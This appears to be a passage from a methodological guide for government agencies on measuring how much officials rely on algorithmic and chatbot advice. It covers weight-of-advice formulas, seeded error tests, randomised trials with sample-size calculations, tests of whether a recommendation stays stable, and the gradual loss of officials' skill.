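Suppose an official expects 400 applications to a grant programme. The model predicts 600, and the official revises the estimate to 550. The weight of advice is (550 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400), or 0.75, so the official moved three-quarters of the way towards the model's figure. A weight of 0 means the official kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted the model's.

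The formula divides by the gap between the official's first estimate and the advice, so the weight is undefined when the two are equal. It is also unstable when the gap is small. If the official starts at 400, the model predicts 402 and the official ends at 410, the weight is 5.

How an agency combines weights can change the result a great deal. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an experiment in which 69 people on a university course played city managers and made forecasts of this kind. When they had advice only from the city's official AI tool, the average weight on it was 0.38. The weight was 0.65 when calculated from all the forecasts pooled together. Pooling gave more influence to forecasts with a large gap between the first estimate and the advice.

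If one official moves 80 units toward a model forecast that is 100 units away, and another does not move toward one that is 10 units away, their weights are 0.80 and 0, and the average is 0.40. The pooled method multiplies each weight by the square of the gap between the official and the model, so the first forecast counts 100 times as much as the second, and the result is 0.79. The average better describes a typical decision, while the pooled figure better describes what happens when officials and the model are far apart. An agency should choose between them before it sees the results.

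For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is how often officials switch to the advice after first disagreeing with it. Some people change their minds on a second look even without advice, so the agency should also ask some officials to decide twice with nothing new in between.

The method's main weakness is that it changes what officials do. Writing down an answer first may make some officials think harder than usual or feel obliged to defend it. Others may make a careless first guess because they know advice is coming, which would exaggerate the tool's influence. Liu and Sinchaisri discouraged careless guesses by making the first forecast count for a quarter of each round's score. An agency could get a similar effect by withholding the advice in a few cases, without saying beforehand which ones, so that any first judgement might be final.

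Reading the whole file before seeing a summary also takes up the time the summary is supposed to save, so an agency would probably do this for only a sample of cases. In some offices, recording a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's advice would take just a moment. Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado teams listened to the full account of the allegation before anyone looked up the score. The teams could have noted a provisional decision then.

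### Right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected

If the agency later learns which decisions were right, it can use first judgements to measure whether officials follow the right advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that researchers have used since 2023:

*right advice accepted = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the official was wrong at first and the advice was right*

*wrong advice rejected = right first decisions kept ÷ cases where the official was right at first and the advice was wrong*

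In 100 hypothetical yes-or-no cases, an official's first decision conflicts with the advice. The advice is right in 60 cases and the official in the other 40. The table shows how four officials might respond.

| Official | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 40 |
| Never follows it | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 60 |
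| Follows three-quarters of it at random | 45 of 60 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 45 |
| Can often tell when it is wrong | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 25 |

An agency needs both measures because an official can score 100% on one of them just by accepting all advice or rejecting all of it. The last two officials accept the same share of right advice, so the agency can tell that one of them is choosing at random only by looking at how they handle wrong advice.

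The two percentages add up to 100 for an official who does not distinguish good advice from bad. A total well above 100 shows that an official can tell them apart. In this example, the advice is right more often than the official's first decision, so always following it is better than choosing at random. Encouraging officials to override more often would therefore do harm unless they could tell which advice to override.

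Both measures leave out cases where the official's initial judgment already matched the tool's advice. If the official and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, both may be wrong in many cases without affecting either percentage.

### Seeded error tests

In a seeded error test, an agency places known mistakes among a tool's outputs and counts how many of them officials catch. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it.

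In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The test results predicted how well officers did when people hired by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, even though officers at an international airport in an earlier study had thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

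Missing an inserted gun does no harm, because the bag never contained one, but a caseworker who misses a planted error might refuse benefits to someone entitled to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a field trial of wrong scores in child protection would not be ethically feasible. For decisions that could do serious harm, an agency should therefore test officials on closed or invented cases.

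An agency can invent an applicant and send the case through its normal workflow instead of altering a real applicant's file. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a public laboratory in Houston sends mock cases through sections such as toxicology and firearms. The laboratory's staff first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the mock cases would look real. *Covert Testing*, an older page from the American airport security agency TSA, explains that the agency uses government employees in its covert tests and never asks passengers to take part.

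If an agency plants errors in live cases, it should limit them to decisions it can hold back. The software should stop the decision from taking effect and reveal the error as soon as the official has finished. A colleague who never saw the wrong output should then make the real decision, because the error may still influence the first official. Someone outside the team should keep the list of errors and check that none has affected a real decision.

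The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot, because they have to notice that something is missing. If an agency planted only wrong dates and names, its officials could do well on the test and still fail to notice when a police visit had been left out.

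Measuring individuals takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. They cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula, which fitted their data, predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

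*new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)*

If 100 tests per person give a reliability of 0.7, an agency would need about 170 per person to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. A caseworker who handles 10 cases a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would take well over a year to complete even 100 tests. Most agencies should therefore measure the office as a whole. If staff together catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the office's true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%.

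Officials may check more carefully if they know about the tests. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason to prefer tests that forensic examiners can't recognise, since recognisable tests may overstate their accuracy. An agency can tell staff that it sometimes plants errors without saying when, which is more honest than complete secrecy but won't remove the effect. Planting errors also makes them more common, and people are better at spotting things that appear more often. Both effects may be good for the public, but officials probably catch a smaller share of errors when no tests are running.

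Rewards and penalties could distort the results further. Some airports reward or punish officers according to their scores. A caseworker scored this way could catch every planted error by rejecting everything the tool produced, so the agency should also count how often officials reject outputs that the agency has checked and found to be right.

### Withholding the advice at random

The strongest evidence that advice changes real decisions comes from a trial like the one in Dane County, where officials saw the advice in a random half of cases. As Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, the people whose cases are in the trial should not know whether the official saw the advice, because knowing could affect their later behaviour.

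The number of cases needed depends mainly on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. If *p₁* is the agreement rate without the advice and *p₂* the rate with it, then

*cases per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The figure 7.84 comes from two common choices. One is 80% power, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The other is the 5% significance level, meaning that there is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the advice has no effect. For a rise in agreement from 70% to 75%, which is close to what happened in Dane County, the calculation is

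*7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 = 1,247*

The agency needs about 1,250 cases in each group, or 2,500 in all. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 per group, and detecting a rise from 70% to 72.5% would take about 5,100.

These numbers apply only if each case is a separate decision. If officials decide about a whole family at once, the agency should count families rather than children. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group for the whole trial, even if someone reported the family again. Otherwise, workers who were supposed to decide without a score might have remembered one from an earlier report.

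The agency should also record whether officials look at the advice. The Colorado teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. If a trial found that advice raised agreement by 5 points, and officials had looked at it in 73% of cases, then agreement in those cases would have risen by nearly 7 points, assuming that advice nobody looked at had no effect.

Officials who do not get the advice may ask a chatbot of their own. In some of Liu and Sinchaisri's rounds, participants saw advice from the city's tool and advice labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's tool, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first estimate. An agency that withheld only its own tool could find little change in decisions and conclude that its staff did not depend on AI, when they had switched to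 another source. A short anonymous survey would help show how common such switching is.

Staff will usually know about the trial, as they did in Colorado, and may examine the advice more carefully than they normally would. The agency can check for this in its logs. If officials opened 40% of case files before the trial and 80% during it, the trial's result is a poor guide to normal practice.

A trial may be unfair to people whose cases are decided without a tool that could have helped them. In the Colorado trial, children whose teams could see the score had fewer hospital admissions for injury afterwards. But nobody knew that beforehand, and the full Dane County trial found no such benefit. When an agency doesn't know whether its tool helps, giving the advice in every case may also harm people. The best time for a trial is before the tool reaches every office, since people in the group without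 advice are then treated as everyone was before. The agency should leave out cases where the law requires the advice, and ask an independent panel to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Once there is good evidence that a tool prevents serious harm, withholding it is much harder to justify.

### What a small agency could do

An office with 400 cases a year would need more than six years to collect 2,500. If it ran the trial for one year, with 200 cases in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points. A one-year trial may still be worth running if managers suspect that staff accept almost all the algorithm's advice.

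Recording first judgements takes fewer cases, because the office sees each decision both before and after the advice. If officials switch to the advice in 10 of 100 cases, the true rate of switching is probably between about 5% and 17%. Officials could review 100 closed files this way over a few afternoons. Several small agencies that use the same tool could also run one trial together, provided that each office assigns its own cases at random. Otherwise, differences between the offices could look like an effect of the advice.

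An agency without the resources for any of this can still log whether officials open the source file. It can then take 50 cases where the first official didn't open the file and ask a second official to decide them again from the full file. This won't measure dependence precisely, but it could reveal a serious problem.

### One-off policy choices

A ministry may decide only once in a decade whether to build a railway, so it can't compare thousands of similar decisions. Policy staff also tend to use chatbots in long conversations that contain no clear recommendation to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an early suggestion can influence everything that follows, so comparing the chatbot's last answer with the staff's final paper may miss much of its effect.

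As an easy precaution, a team can write down its provisional view before opening the chatbot. Half a page listing the options, the preferred one and the main doubts would let the team see later what had changed.

For an important question, a ministry could ask two teams to each write a briefing from the same documents by the same deadline, with only one team using the model. It could then compare the options they considered, the objections they missed and what they recommended. Two teams may disagree for reasons unrelated to the model, so a single comparison proves little. The results would be more informative if the ministry repeated the exercise on several questions and the teams took turns using the model. The teams should not talk to each other until they finish, and the ministry would need to keep the instructions, source documents, prompts and drafts. Using two teams doubles the staff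 time, so a half-day exercise may be more realistic than two full briefings.

A ministry can also rerun a recorded prompt, with changes to its framing like those AlgorithmWatch tested or with a different model. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, set out a series of tests for a choice between two options. Suppose a model recommended subsidising bus fares rather than repairing roads. The tests would go as follows:

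1. Ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes.
2. Swap the order of the options, or reword the question without changing its meaning.
3. Make the question more specific, for example by asking about rural areas or a year with a tight budget.
4. Broaden it, for example to transport policy in the whole region.

Vardi and Sedoc say a recommendation has no support if it fails either of the first two tests. If it passes both but changes when the question becomes more specific, it has only conditional support, and the answers show which conditions matter. It has the strongest support if it passes all four tests. Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 questions with seven models. For every model, people tended to agree more on the recommendations with stronger support, although the link was not statistically significant for one model.

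If the ministry chose buses because the model recommended them, and the model recommends road repairs when the options are swapped, then the policy depended partly on the order of the options in the prompt. But rerunning the prompt tests only the advice. To learn whether officials would have followed the opposite advice, the ministry could show it to colleagues who had not seen the original and ask what they would recommend.

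Rerunning a prompt requires the full conversation, any attached documents, the instructions the software added, and the name and version of the model. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, a ministry can still run the prompt on another one, but this tests how much the choice of model matters, not how stable the original answer was.

An agency can trace claims even without access to the original model. For each important claim in the final paper, an official looks for where it first appeared in the dated notes, chatbot outputs and drafts. Suppose a paper gives eight reasons for closing a training programme, and three of them first appeared in a chatbot's answer. If the team never checked those three against another source, it relied on the chatbot for them. The ministry can then ask whether the other five reasons are enough to justify closure. This method can't detect options the chatbot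 left out, and it can overstate the chatbot's influence if the team would have found the same reasons elsewhere.

Policy questions often have no agreed right answer. An agency can still measure whether advice changed a decision, but it needs a standard of quality to say whether officials relied on the advice too much or too little. It could ask experts to judge the two teams' briefings without knowing which team had used the model. Experts may disagree about whether to close the programme, but they can usually agree on whether a briefing got its facts right and dealt with the main objections. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging the outcome instead of the text, which can mean waiting weeks or longer. Outcomes also depend on luck, so a good result doesn't prove the advice was good.

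Vardi and Sedoc's tests help somewhat when neither outcomes nor experts are available, because an unstable recommendation is a poor basis for a decision, whatever the right answer is. A stable recommendation may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Slow loss of skill

Officials who use a tool for years may become worse at deciding without it. A trial of a few months will miss this, because the officials in it learned the job before it began. The Allegheny call workers who coped with wrong scores had all learned to screen calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool arrived would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

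Loss of skill can make a tool look better. Suppose officials get 80% of cases right without advice and 85% with it when the tool is new. Five years later they still get 85% right with the tool but only 70% without it. A trial would then find that the advice raises accuracy by 15 points instead of 5. Managers might think the tool had improved, although the larger gain came from officials getting worse at deciding without it.

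To detect a loss of skill, an agency needs to measure officials' unaided work before it introduces the tool and at regular intervals afterwards. Once a year, it could ask officials to decide a set of closed cases with known answers, without the tool's advice. Some cases should be the same every year, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a loss of skill, and officials should not learn the answers. The agency could also compare officials who trained before the tool arrived with those who trained after it, once both groups have similar experience. This comparison is weaker because recruitment and training may have changed in the meantime.

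For a stronger test, the agency would randomly assign some officials to work without the tool for a year or more, then compare how well they and their colleagues decide the same cases without it. Few agencies would agree to this. An easier option is to have every official decide a few cases a week without advice, which also gives them practice. But if the practice helps them keep their skills, the agency will measure a smaller loss of skill than it would find in an office that uses the tool for every case.

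There is little evidence about how much skill government officials lose by relying on algorithmic advice. Raees and Papangelis report that studies of reliance rarely measure loss of skill, and most are too short to detect it. Some loss may not matter. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that people can safely lose some speed at mental arithmetic because calculators are so reliable, but argue that language models make more mistakes and affect broader abilities, such as critical reasoning. An agency might decide that its staff no longer need to calculate a risk score by hand, but they will still need to understand a case file well enough to notice when the score or summary is wrong, and to keep working when the tool fails.
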